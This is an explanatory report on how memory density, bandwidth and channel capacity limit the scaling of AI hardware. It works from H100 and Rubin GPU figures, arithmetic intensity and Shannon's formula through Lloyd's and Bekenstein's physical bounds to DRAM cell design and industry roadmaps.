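# Memory density, bandwidth and channel capacity as physical limits on scaling AI systems

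## Memory, bandwidth and channel capacity in an AI system

A large language model consists of a very long list of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure for multiplying them with an input. To run one, a computer has to store the weights, move them to the circuits that do the multiplying and, because the largest models do not fit on one chip, send partial results between chips and sometimes between sites. Memory density, the number of bits that fit into a given area or volume, limits how much a machine of a given size can store. Bandwidth, the amount of data that crosses a given boundary per second, limits how fast the machine can use what it stores. Channel capacity, the highest rate at which a noisy link can carry data with as few errors as desired, limits how fast the link can deliver data, however well the equipment at each end is engineered.

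These ceilings have become a larger concern as chips have got better at arithmetic. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, argue that memory, not arithmetic, is the decisive constraint on hardware for language models. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, similarly hold that peak arithmetic speed rarely limits a system by itself. Both claims are about current machines. Whether physics itself is the limit is a separate question, and talk of AI "hitting a physical wall" tends to confuse the two.

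### The path of one weight

The H100 (NVIDIA, 2022) is an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Each weight is first stored as one or two bytes in a file on a disk. The server's CPU reads the file and sends it over a connection called PCIe, at up to 64 GB per second in each direction, to the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The H100 has 80 GB of HBM, which consists of stacked DRAM chips in the same package as the accelerator. DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and needs constant refreshing, but it is dense.

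When the accelerator needs the weight, it copies it from HBM into SRAM on the processor chip. SRAM stores each bit in several transistors, so it is fast but takes far more area per bit than HBM. A 50 MB cache serves the whole chip. Each of the chip's 132 processing blocks also has 256 KB for data in current use and another 256 KB of registers, which Modular's *GPU memory* describes as directly available to the arithmetic units. On-chip memory totals less than 120 MB, roughly a seven-hundredth of what the HBM holds. From a register the weight enters a tensor core, a circuit that multiplies small blocks of matrices. The tensor core multiplies the weight by a number from the input and adds the product to a running sum. Other data soon overwrite the on-chip copy, so if the chip needs the weight again a moment later, it usually has to fetch it from HBM again.

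The sum may have to go to another chip. On an H100, it travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between accelerators, which carries 900 GB per second in total, or 450 GB per second in each direction. Chips farther away can be reached only through a slower network. Reading 80 GB from the H100's own HBM, at 3.35 TB per second, takes about 24 milliseconds. Fetching the same data takes about 180 milliseconds from a neighbouring accelerator and 1.25 seconds from the host server.

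What makes these trips depends on the job. A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being roughly a word or part of one. In the opening phase, prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt in parallel. In the second phase, decode, it produces one token, appends it, and runs the model again for the next. Each run reads the weights and also the KV cache, stored results for all the earlier tokens that save the chip from recomputing them. The size of the cache in bytes, at 16 bits per number, is

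2 × layers × key-value heads × width of a head × tokens × 2

where the first 2 covers the two kinds of stored result (keys and values) and the last is the two bytes per number. For Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, Patel and Singh put the weights at 140 GB, already too much for one H100, and the cache at 1.3 GB for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 43 GB for one of 128,000. Every conversation needs its own cache. Four long ones therefore take up more memory than the model.

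Training needs more memory than inference. Besides the weights, it must store the activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass, which are reused in the backward pass), a gradient for each weight, and the optimizer state, which consists of running statistics used to compute the next update. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, so it triples the total arithmetic. When many chips hold copies of the model and each works on different text, they must also sum their gradients before any chip can update its weights. This exchange is called an all-reduce. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that with N chips, each must receive at least 2(N − 1)/N numbers per weight for every update, which is close to two when N is large.

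### Bandwidth, latency and the capacity of a channel

A bandwidth figure is useful only if the reader knows which boundary the data crosses. The H100's bandwidth is 3.35 TB per second between HBM and the processor chip, and 900 GB per second between the H100 and other accelerators.

Latency is the delay before a piece of data arrives, and more bandwidth does not remove it. A 50 KB message takes two microseconds over a link with a delay of one microsecond and a bandwidth of 50 GB per second, so half of that time is delay. Doubling the bandwidth cuts the total to one and a half microseconds, but no increase in bandwidth can bring it below one. For a message of a few bytes, the delay is nearly all of the transfer time.

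For channel capacity there is an exact law. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) contains the result that engineers now call the Shannon-Hartley formula:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width in hertz of the band of frequencies that the channel passes, and S and N are the average power of the signal and of the noise within that band. B is "bandwidth" in the older, radio engineer's sense, but elsewhere in this report the word means data per second. When the signal is a thousand times stronger than the noise, a channel can carry about 10 bits per second for each hertz. Doubling the signal power raises that to about 11. Once the signal is strong, extra power therefore adds little capacity, whereas doubling B at the same signal-to-noise ratio doubles the capacity.

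The formula has a geometric explanation. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, showed that 2BT numbers suffice to describe a signal that lasts T seconds and stays within the band, so each possible signal is a point in a space of 2BT dimensions. Noise moves the point, and for long signals the received point almost certainly lies near the surface of a small ball around the original, with radius proportional to √N. Together, the received signals fill a larger ball with radius proportional to √(S + N). The receiver can tell two messages apart only if their small balls do not overlap, so the number of usable messages cannot exceed the ratio of the larger ball's volume to a small ball's, which is (1 + S/N) to the power BT. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio, divided by T, is C.

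Shannon also proved that suitable codes can come arbitrarily close to C with arbitrarily few errors. These codes add delay, because the transmitter must collect a long block of bits before it can choose the signal that stands for the block. The best schemes without such delay that Shannon plotted in 1949 needed about 8 decibels more power than the ideal, a factor of six. Widening the band also lets in more noise, so if the signal power stays fixed, capacity levels off at about 1.44 times its value in the band where signal and noise are equal.

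### Arithmetic intensity

Inside a chip, the important quantity is usually arithmetic intensity, the number of operations performed per byte moved. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), course material from a supercomputing school at Argonne National Laboratory, cautions that the bytes moved should include only those that travel to and from DRAM after caching, because this total can differ a lot from the bytes a program requests.

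Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × K × N multiply-accumulates, each of which is one multiplication and one addition, or two floating-point operations (FLOP). With 8-bit numbers and ideal caching, the chip reads MK + KN bytes and writes MN bytes. For square matrices of side n, this is n³ multiply-accumulates for 3n² bytes, an intensity of n/3 multiply-accumulates per byte.

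An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates per second at 8-bit precision and read 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from HBM. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph divide the one by the other and get about 299 multiply-accumulates per byte. To keep the chip fully busy, n/3 must reach 299, which gives a side of about 896. With matrices of side 300, the multiplication would take 27 nanoseconds and the reading 81, and the arithmetic units would stand idle two thirds of the time. (Matrices this small fit into on-chip SRAM, so a program that reuses them there can avoid the penalty. The weights of a large model do not fit.)

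Multiplying a matrix by a vector is far less efficient. The chip still has to read the whole matrix, but it uses each weight only once, so the intensity is just under one multiply-accumulate per byte, whatever the size of the matrix. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights occupies 67 MB. Reading it from HBM takes 20 microseconds, but multiplying it by one vector takes only 0.07 microseconds of arithmetic, so the H100 runs at about a third of one percent of its peak. Multiplying the same matrix by another of equal size requires 60 microseconds of reading and writing and 550 of arithmetic, so the chip does 8,192 times the work in about 27 times the time.

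Decode mostly has low arithmetic intensity, meaning few operations per byte read from memory, because a single new token enters each layer as a single vector. The standard remedy is to serve many users together. If B sequences each contribute one vector, the chip reads each weight once and uses it B times. With 8-bit weights, this raises the intensity to roughly B multiply-accumulates per byte, as long as B is small compared with the matrix dimensions. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the threshold at which arithmetic replaces memory bandwidth as the limit at about 240 tokens for one of Google's TPU accelerators and just under 300 for the H100, both at 16 bits. Changing the precision of weights and arithmetic together hardly moves this threshold, because halving the bytes per number typically also doubles the speed of the arithmetic.

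Reading the KV cache has low arithmetic intensity at any batch size, because each sequence has its own cache and there is no shared matrix to reuse. Prefill and training have higher intensity because they process many tokens with the same weights at once. Engineers therefore call prefill and training compute-bound and decode memory-bound, though training can lose this advantage when it is spread over so many chips that each gets only a small piece of the matrix.

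The same reasoning applies to communication between chips. The textbook's example splits one multiplication over two TPUs, each of which handles half of the inner dimension D and sends its partial sums to the other over a 45 GB per second link. Increasing D adds arithmetic without increasing the number of partial sums, so the threshold depends on D rather than the batch size. Arithmetic takes longer than communication only when D exceeds about 8,755.

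Newer accelerators set a higher bar. NVIDIA lists the following for its current Rubin GPU, beside which the H100 looks modest in every respect except balance:

| | H100 | Rubin GPU | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-accumulates per second, 8-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 8.75 × 10¹⁵ | 8.8× |
| HBM capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6× |
| HBM bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.7× |
| NVLink bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 3.3× |
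| Multiply-accumulates per byte read from HBM | 299 | 456 | 1.5× |
| Square matrix needed to keep it busy | 896 | about 1,370 | 1.5× |

Memory capacity and every kind of bandwidth have grown more slowly than arithmetic throughput. *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes the same trend over a longer series of chips. Decode has not become slower, because bandwidth is still 5.7 times what it was, but workloads with low arithmetic intensity can use a shrinking share of the advertised throughput.

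### Kinds of limit, and when a limit binds

Shannon's formula sets a physical limit on a channel's capacity. For a given bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N, no code or future invention can carry more than C bits per second with negligible errors. The limit applies to one channel under those conditions, so an engineer who needs more capacity can widen the band, raise the signal power or lay a second cable.

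The H100's generation of HBM and the way it is attached limit memory bandwidth to 3.35 TB per second. This is a limit of the technology, not of the laws of physics, as the Rubin GPU reads its memory almost six times as fast.

A supply limit restricts how much of an existing product people can buy. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency on a shortage of HBM that began in 2025 and that the agency expects to last until at least the end of 2027. They take the shortage as a strong sign that memory has become the binding constraint "both economically and technically". The economic claim follows from the shortage, but the technical claim does not, because a memory chip can sell out even when it is fast enough for its job. The low arithmetic intensity of decode is better evidence for the technical claim.

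A limit is binding if relaxing it would make the system larger, faster or cheaper. Doubling the H100's HBM bandwidth would cut the matrix-vector product above from 20 microseconds to 10, but the product of two large matrices would still take 550. Doubling the arithmetic speed instead would cut the large product to 275 microseconds and leave the matrix-vector product at 20. Bandwidth is therefore the binding limit for one job and arithmetic speed for the other, even on the same chip. For the product of two matrices of side 896, the two limits coincide, and relaxing only one of them would not make it faster.

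A chip's memory bandwidth and peak arithmetic rate do not always predict its decode speed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares an H100 with an L40S, an NVIDIA chip with less than half the memory bandwidth, on decode with 32 sequences at a time. The L40S was faster, even though the arithmetic intensity was low enough that the H100 should have been. The multiplications were too small to split into enough parallel pieces to fill the H100, so much of it sat idle, and neither memory bandwidth nor peak arithmetic was the binding limit.

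Relaxing one limit can also ease another. *Computation-Bandwidth-Memory Trade-offs* (Fan, Weng and Li, 2025) describes how designers trade the three resources in its title. The KV cache is a familiar example, since it uses memory to save computation. Extra HBM capacity leaves room for the caches of more conversations, which allows a larger batch. The chip then does more arithmetic with each weight it reads, even though the extra capacity does not itself increase bandwidth. On a server whose memory is full, capacity can therefore limit speed.

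## Limits set by physical law on one kilogram of matter

Some limits on memory and speed apply to every possible technology. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculates them for an "ultimate laptop", an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. The calculation uses only constants of nature: the speed of light c; the reduced Planck constant ħ, which sets the scale of quantum effects; Boltzmann's constant k, which converts temperature into energy; and the gravitational constant G.

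### Energy limits speed and entropy limits memory

To perform a logical operation, a computer has to pass from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds for this. It can therefore perform at most

2E/πħ

operations per second. By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If the computer could put all of it to work, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Parallel design doesn't raise this number. If N circuits share the energy equally, each runs N times more slowly and the total stays the same.

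How much information matter can store depends on how many distinct states it can be in. A system with W states has a capacity of log₂ W bits. Its entropy is S = k ln W, so its capacity is also S/(k ln 2) bits, and a kilogram of matter in a litre can store the most when its entropy is highest. Calculating that maximum entropy exactly would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, so Lloyd estimates it by supposing that the whole kilogram is converted into light. The photons fill the litre at a temperature of about 590 million kelvin, and their entropy corresponds to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Allowing other kinds of particle changes the estimate little, because 10,000 times as many kinds would increase the memory only tenfold.

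Lloyd compares the inside of this laptop to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting errors also produces heat, and he calculates that the laptop would overheat if it made more than about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

A less extreme design leaves the matter intact and stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ nuclei, and ordinary electromagnetic forces could flip each bit about 10¹⁵ times per second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Its memory is about two million times smaller than the physical limit, and its speed is ten orders of magnitude lower. Lloyd therefore expects the memory limit to be easier to approach than the speed limit, and notes that small quantum computers already stored bits on single atoms when the paper appeared.

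### The Bekenstein bound and the density of ordinary matter

Forecasts that mention a physical limit on memory usually cite a different one, the Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A region of radius R that contains total energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, or 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram per metre of radius. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so the bound for Lloyd's kilogram is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, about 75 billion times what the photons can store.

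Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the limits on very large computers, calls the thermodynamic bound much stronger in practice. The two bounds differ because the Bekenstein bound is proportional to energy times radius, ER, while the number of bits in a sphere of radiation grows only as (ER)^(3/4). For a kilogram in a litre, ER is about 10⁴¹ in units of ħc, so the difference in exponents alone produces a factor of 20 billion.

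Black holes reach the Bekenstein bound, but they make poor memories at this mass. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, and the bound allows only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or just under 5 petabytes, in so small a sphere. Sandberg calculates that the bound would allow a single hydrogen atom about four million bits, far more than any known technique can store in one.

*What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (Hayden and Wang, 2023) uses a theoretical quantum channel to test whether a bound on entropy also limits the information that someone can actually use. The channel's capacity for ordinary bits and for quantum bits stayed within the bound that applies to the receiver, so the usual reading of the bound held for ordinary data. The bound generally did not limit "zero-bits", a more exotic resource, unless both sender and receiver were confined.

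For solid matter at ordinary temperatures, Sandberg uses chemistry instead. DNA stores one bit in 32 atoms, and a proposed molecular switch needs 29. The densest scheme in the review, taken from work on nanotechnology, is a carbon chain in which hydrogen and fluorine atoms stand for the two values of a bit. With room for packing and for the devices that read it, this scheme needs about 10 atoms per bit, which gives on the order of 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, which today's memory chips are very far from reaching, the 288 GB in a Rubin GPU's high-bandwidth memory would fit into a cube less than 8 micrometres on a side, about the width of a red blood cell.

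| How one kilogram stores data | Bits |
|---|---|
| Bekenstein bound for a one-litre sphere | 1.6 × 10⁴² |
| Light at 590 million kelvin in one litre | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
| One bit per atomic nucleus | about 10²⁵ |
| Ten atoms per bit | about 10²⁴ |
| Black hole | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |

Ten atoms per bit is the most useful figure for an engineer, but it is the least secure as a physical limit because it depends on a particular molecular design, and a better design could beat it. It also covers only storage, not the heat released by erasing and rewriting bits. Sandberg calculates that a cubic centimetre holding only 10¹² bits, each erased and rewritten 10¹⁵ times per second, would give off at least 2.8 million watts and vaporise.

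### Moving data in and out

Slow data transfer would be a serious problem for Lloyd's atomic memory. Reading 10²³ bits through a connection that carries 10¹² bits per second would take about 3,200 years, which Lloyd rounds to 10,000. The Rubin GPU's memory connection is about 150 times faster, but would still take about 21 years to read that many bits. The same GPU reads its own 288 GB in 15 milliseconds. Lloyd concludes that a memory of this size needs higher throughput and many parallel connections.

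Geometry limits how many connections there can be. Markov (2014) points out in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* that the number of input and output links grows with the perimeter of a flat chip or the surface area of a solid one, while capacity grows with the area or the volume. A cube with sides twice as long holds eight times the data but has only four times the surface area, so it takes twice as long to empty. Physical law alone allows data to leave through a surface far faster than wires attached to cold matter can carry it. The radiation from Lloyd's laptop could carry about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second, enough to empty its memory in 0.3 nanoseconds.

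Each transmitted bit also needs a minimum of energy, which follows from the Shannon-Hartley formula, C = B log₂(1 + S/N). Thermal noise at temperature T has a power of kT for each hertz of the band, so N = kTB. A transmitter that uses signal power S and sends at full capacity spends S/C joules per bit. Writing x for the signal-to-noise ratio S/N, this is

S/C = kT ln 2 × x / ln(1 + x)

The logarithm ln(1 + x) is smaller than x, so the last fraction is greater than one and approaches one as x approaches zero. The least energy per bit is therefore kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Lloyd gives the same minimum, and Sandberg writes it as kT, which agrees if information is counted in natural units instead of bits.

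A transmitter gets close to the minimum only by spreading a weak signal over a very wide band, where each hertz carries almost nothing. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, a bit takes 145 times the minimum. An engineer who wants as many bits as possible from one wire thus has to pay for them in energy. (The derivation suits copper wires. At the frequencies of visible or infrared light, room-temperature heat adds little noise, and the fact that light arrives in discrete photons becomes the main constraint.)

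The minimum energy per bit is small, but dense memory contains a great many bits. Sending out the entire contents of Sandberg's cubic centimetre once per second would take at least 14 watts. At a picojoule per bit, roughly what good links between chips use today, it would take 5 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

Relativity also limits the rate at which information can be sent. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* describes how a limit on storage, combined with causality, becomes a limit on communication. A region of radius R can hold only a limited number of bits, which take at least R/c seconds to reach the next region. Dividing the maximum number of bits by this minimum time cancels R, and Sandberg arrives at about 9 × 10³⁴ bits per second for each joule in the message. Here too, a less general calculation gives a much lower limit. For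 a one-watt beam and a receiver that detects only the energy and arrival time of photons, Sandberg's limit is 2 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, which is still some 8,000 times the rate at which a Rubin GPU exchanges data with other accelerators over NVLink.

### The delay set by the speed of light

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and no signal is faster. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later post by Sandberg, applies this limit to a computer whose parts must stay in step. If a signal has to cross the machine within one cycle, a nanosecond cycle limits the radius to 15 centimetres, or half that if a reply has to return within the same cycle. A computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, slightly smaller than the Earth, could run at only 25 cycles per second. Larger or faster machines are possible, but their parts have to work independently for many cycles between messages.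 In Lloyd's laptop, each bit could flip about 10¹⁰ times while a signal crossed the machine.

The speed of light already limits ordinary chips. Markov notes that at 5 GHz, light in a vacuum travels roughly the length of the chip in one cycle. Signals in real wires are slower and need much more than one cycle to cross the chip.

The delay also limits how much parallel hardware can speed up a calculation. Markov takes this limit from a 1988 paper by David Fisher. After t steps, a processor can have received data only from processors within a distance proportional to t. On a flat chip there are at most about t² of these, and each has performed at most t steps, so the output can depend on at most about t³ operations. A calculation that takes T steps on one processor therefore needs at least about T^(1/3) steps on a flat grid, however many processors the grid has. In three dimensions the exponent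 is 1/4. Ignoring constant factors, a calculation that takes 10¹² steps on one processor needs at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block.

AI systems depend on matrix multiplication. In the standard theoretical model of parallel computing, which ignores distance, the number of steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of the matrix size. Fisher's argument rules out such slow growth in physical space.

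### Why the most general bounds constrain so little

Markov sorts the known limits by how closely real machines can approach them. Markov judges bounds like Lloyd's, which start from energy and mass, too loose to obstruct practical computers, and calls Fisher's bound one of the few that are reasonably tight. Lloyd's bounds are so loose that, by his own numbers, computers would take 250 years to reach the ultimate laptop even if they kept improving at the historical pace of Moore's law. When Markov wrote, the semiconductor industry's roadmap projected that Moore's law would last another 10 to 20 years.

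Lloyd's bound on speed assumes almost nothing about how a computer is built, so it omits almost everything that limits a real one. It treats the computer's whole mass as usable energy, although nearly all the energy of a real chip is in the mass of its atoms and unavailable for computation. It also leaves out the wires, which according to Markov account for most of a modern chip's volume and delay.

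Tighter limits carry the opposite risk, because they depend on assumptions that engineers may find a way around. Markov's example is the diffraction limit in chip manufacturing. By the usual formula, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres cannot print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers nevertheless used this light to make the 14-nanometre generation of chips, by distorting the mask so that the blurred image had the intended shape.

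### From physical limits to forecasts

Forecasters use physical limits to estimate how much AI hardware could still improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, measures progress in floating-point operations per joule. It starts from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. The minimum energy for sending a bit is the same, although the process is different. One joule is therefore enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, against about 10¹³ today, which leaves room for roughly six orders of magnitude of improvement. Forethought expects only about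 two of these from the current kind of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle exceed this ceiling.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that if AI automation becomes widespread, physical limits are very unlikely to stop it from raising economic growth to 30 percent a year this century. They argue that physical law would allow 10⁴⁰ operations per year on Earth, enough to simulate 10¹⁷ workers, or about ten million times the present population.

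That figure depends on the assumed efficiency. At Forethought's ceiling, 10⁴⁰ operations per year would need about 10 terawatts, less than the world uses now. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a much lower ceiling of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, the estimated maximum for CMOS, the transistor technology used in present chips. At that efficiency, the same computation would take 8 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than all the sunlight that Erdil and Besiroglu count as reaching the Earth. *GATE* limits computing to the equivalent of 1 percent of the Earth's sunlight, which caps it at 2 × 10³⁸ operations per year. *GATE* describes this cap as a physical limit, but by the distinction drawn earlier it is partly a limit of a given technology. Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion still holds under the lower cap, which would allow 2 × 10¹⁵ simulated workers, about 250,000 for every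 person alive.

*GATE* also slows progress before it reaches a ceiling. Once hardware efficiency, measured in operations per dollar, is halfway to its maximum on a logarithmic scale, it improves at half the rate it otherwise would. The model's list of fundamental limits includes Shannon's and Bekenstein's, but its ceilings all apply to computation, and its equations have no separate terms for memory or bandwidth.

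Any argument that moves from operations per joule to AI systems as a whole is weak if it leaves out the bandwidth and energy needed to move data. If chips gained the full six orders of magnitude in arithmetic at the same power, but memory bandwidth stayed the same, a Rubin GPU would need to do 456 million multiply-accumulates for every byte it read, instead of 456, to stay busy. It would have to multiply square matrices with at least 1.4 billion rows and columns, each holding about 27 million times as many weights as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Generating text for a single user would hardly speed up, because it depends on memory bandwidth. Forethought's estimate includes the bits erased inside an operation but not the energy needed to fetch its inputs. At 10¹³ operations per joule, an operation uses a tenth of a picojoule, which is already less than the energy needed to move one bit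 between chips.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) caps the rate at which an AI system can improve itself at the lowest of the limits set by usable power, input and output bandwidth, and memory bandwidth. When either bandwidth sets the lowest limit, more arithmetic per joule brings no benefit. The model's weak point is that it converts bits to capability with a single constant, which nobody has measured. Without that measurement, the model can show that one shortage makes another irrelevant, but not how capable a system would be at the cap.

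Data movement can still become far more energy-efficient before it reaches its physical limits. A link that uses a picojoule per bit is more than eight orders of magnitude above kT ln 2, so communication has more room to improve its energy efficiency than Forethought finds for arithmetic. Delay over long distances is much closer to its limit, because signals in optical fibre already travel at about two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. On a route of fixed length, no technology can make them more than about one and a half times as fast.

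## How densely a memory chip can store data

Sandberg's ceiling for ordinary matter is one bit for every ten atoms. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) estimate in *The Memory Wall* that a DRAM chip stores each bit as about 40,000 electrons. With far fewer electrons, a 1 would be hard to distinguish from a 0. This need for charge is a large part of why memory chips have almost stopped getting denser.

### How a DRAM cell stores, loses and reads a bit

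A DRAM cell has a capacitor, which holds charge, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip or cuts it off. The cells form a grid. A wire called a wordline runs along each row and switches the row's transistors on and off, and another called a bitline runs along each column and carries charge in and out. To write a row, the chip switches on the row's transistors, sets each bitline to a high or low voltage to fill or empty the capacitors, and then switches the transistors off to trap the charge.

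The charge then leaks away. A cell can keep its data for milliseconds to many hours, according to *ColumnDisturb* (2025), and the memory has to refresh, or rewrite, every row before the weaker cells lose their data. *Towards Memory Specialization* (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a refresh interval of 32 milliseconds for DDR5, the standard memory of current servers. In that time, a leak of a tenth of a picoampere would drain half of the 40,000 electrons. Refreshing can use more than a tenth of a DRAM chip's power.

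To read a cell, the chip connects its capacitor to the bitline, and the charge spreads over both. The capacitor has a capacitance of 6 to 7 femtofarads, so 40,000 electrons put it at about one volt. The bitline is long and touches many other cells, which gives it a capacitance of 30 femtofarads or more. If the bitline starts at half a volt, a full cell raises its voltage by only

0.5 × 6.5 / (6.5 + 30) ≈ 0.09 volts

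and an empty cell lowers it by the same amount. A sense amplifier at the end of the bitline compares this voltage with that of an idle neighbouring bitline and amplifies the difference into a clear 1 or 0. Reading spoils the charge in the cell, but the cell is still connected, so the amplifier also restores it. A refresh is a read whose result never leaves the chip.

The signal would be about 0.05 volts if the capacitor had half the capacitance or had leaked a quarter of its charge. Smaller sense amplifiers are also less sensitive and vary more from one to the next, so designers try to keep the capacitance the same when they shrink the cell.

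The capacitor is a narrow upright cylinder, and the charge it holds at a given voltage depends on the area of its wall, which is proportional to diameter times height. To fit twice as many cells into the same area, the manufacturer must divide the diameter by √2 and multiply the height by √2 to preserve the wall area, which doubles the ratio of height to width. *The Memory Wall* describes capacitors about 1,000 nanometres tall, with ratios approaching 100 to 1, and *Deposition of HfO2 by Remote Plasma ALD for High-Aspect-Ratio Trench Capacitors* reports ratios above 100 to 1 for current ones. The manufacturer must etch a straight hole of this shape for each of a chip's billions of cells and line it with several flawless layers, each a few nanometres thick.

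A better insulator between the capacitor's plates would let it store more charge in the same area. According to *Low‐Voltage and High‐k Properties of Bilayer HZO Capacitors*, strontium titanate and similar oxides hold a lot of charge but tend to leak too much of it. The paper favours a mixture of hafnium and zirconium oxides, which leaks less.

Smaller cells also disturb each other. Repeatedly opening one row can flip bits in the rows beside it, an effect called RowHammer. Mutlu, Olgun and Yüksel (2025), in *Memory-Centric Computing*, report that a few thousand openings are enough in the newest chips, and that attackers can use the effect to take over a computer. Manufacturers have responded with error-correcting codes and with counters that track how often each row opens. Both use some of the space that smaller cells save.

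### Smaller cells at the same cost

In DRAM's best years, its density doubled every 18 months, which is about a hundredfold increase per decade. In the decade before *The Memory Wall* appeared, it only doubled. In *The Future of Memory*, a short position paper from Stanford, Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scaling has effectively ended. They say that DRAM's cost per byte has been flat for more than ten years and that the industry has no plan to reduce it much in the next five. They mainly blame the cost of etching the capacitors and of making transistors that leak very little. Newer manufacturing processes still produce smaller cells, but each cell costs as much as before.

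Memory prices swing so widely that whether they look "flat" depends on the dates you compare. *The Memory Wall* gives a price of about $3 per gigabyte for both the mid-2010s and 2024, with a peak of nearly $5 in between, but elsewhere it gives a tenfold fall in a decade. Even a tenfold fall would be half the earlier pace. The price rises since 2025 come from a shortage and are a poor guide to the cost of making a cell. Li and colleagues call the obstacles "fundamental physical limitations", which seems too strong for DRAM, since they also write that smaller cells remain technically feasible. Under the distinction this report uses, this is a limit of the technology, and it constrains manufacturers through cost.

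An SRAM cell has six transistors, four of which form two inverters in a loop, each holding the other in its current state. It needs no capacitor or refreshing, but it works reliably only if its two halves match closely. As transistors approach atomic dimensions, small manufacturing differences unbalance the halves and reduce the voltage margin that separates a 1 from a 0. Dayo and colleagues explain that ordinary logic tolerates such differences better because each stage of a logic circuit restores the signal to full strength.

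According to Li and colleagues, SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since the 7-nanometre generation of chips. They are also much larger than DRAM cells. *The Memory Wall* gives an area of about 120F² for an SRAM cell and 6F² for a DRAM cell, where F is the smallest feature that the process can print. Ten trillion one-byte weights would fill the on-chip SRAM of more than 83,000 H100s.

Flash, the memory in solid-state drives, got around the problem by stacking cells vertically. A flash cell keeps its charge inside the transistor, behind insulation that holds it without power. Because the cell needs no separate capacitor, manufacturers can deposit many layers of material and etch through them together, creating a column of cells at each point of the printed pattern. The chip can therefore be very dense even if each cell is fairly wide. Asianet Newsable reports in *Micron Says Rival DRAM Design Has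 ‘Fundamental Problems’* that Micron's next generation will have more than 400 layers and twice the bit density of its Gen 9 flash, with production due to start in the second half of 2027. The drawbacks are slow access and cells that wear out after a limited number of writes, although manufacturers are working on a faster kind for AI.

### Plans for denser DRAM

DRAM makers are pursuing two changes to the cell. The more modest one stands the transistor on end beneath the capacitor, which reduces the cell's area from 6F² to 4F². In theory, this fits 50 percent more cells on a chip. Scott DeBoer, Micron's chief technology officer, calls the advantage "a bit of a myth" because the spacing of the capacitors determines the density, however small the transistors are.

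DeBoer's argument fits the geometry of the capacitor, but Micron also has a commercial reason to play down a design that its rivals are developing. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT announced in October 2026 that it would launch a 4F² product for servers by the end of the year, but did not give its capacity or speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT president says company’s first 4F² DRAM will be a server DDR5*. Export controls deny CXMT the machines that print the finest circuits, so even a small gain from a new layout may be worthwhile. Samsung has shown a working design but has no firm date for production. SK hynix is also developing 4F² but is concentrating for now on shrinking its existing cell.

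The more ambitious plan is 3D DRAM, which stacks cells within the chip as flash does. Micron is working on two generations of it but has not published dates or layer counts. DeBoer said in autumn 2026 that DRAM was "nearing atomic limits", but he also expected several more generations of flat DRAM (Tom's Hardware, *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap*). Micron expects the next flat generation, due in the second half of 2027, to store roughly 25 percent more bits in the same area.

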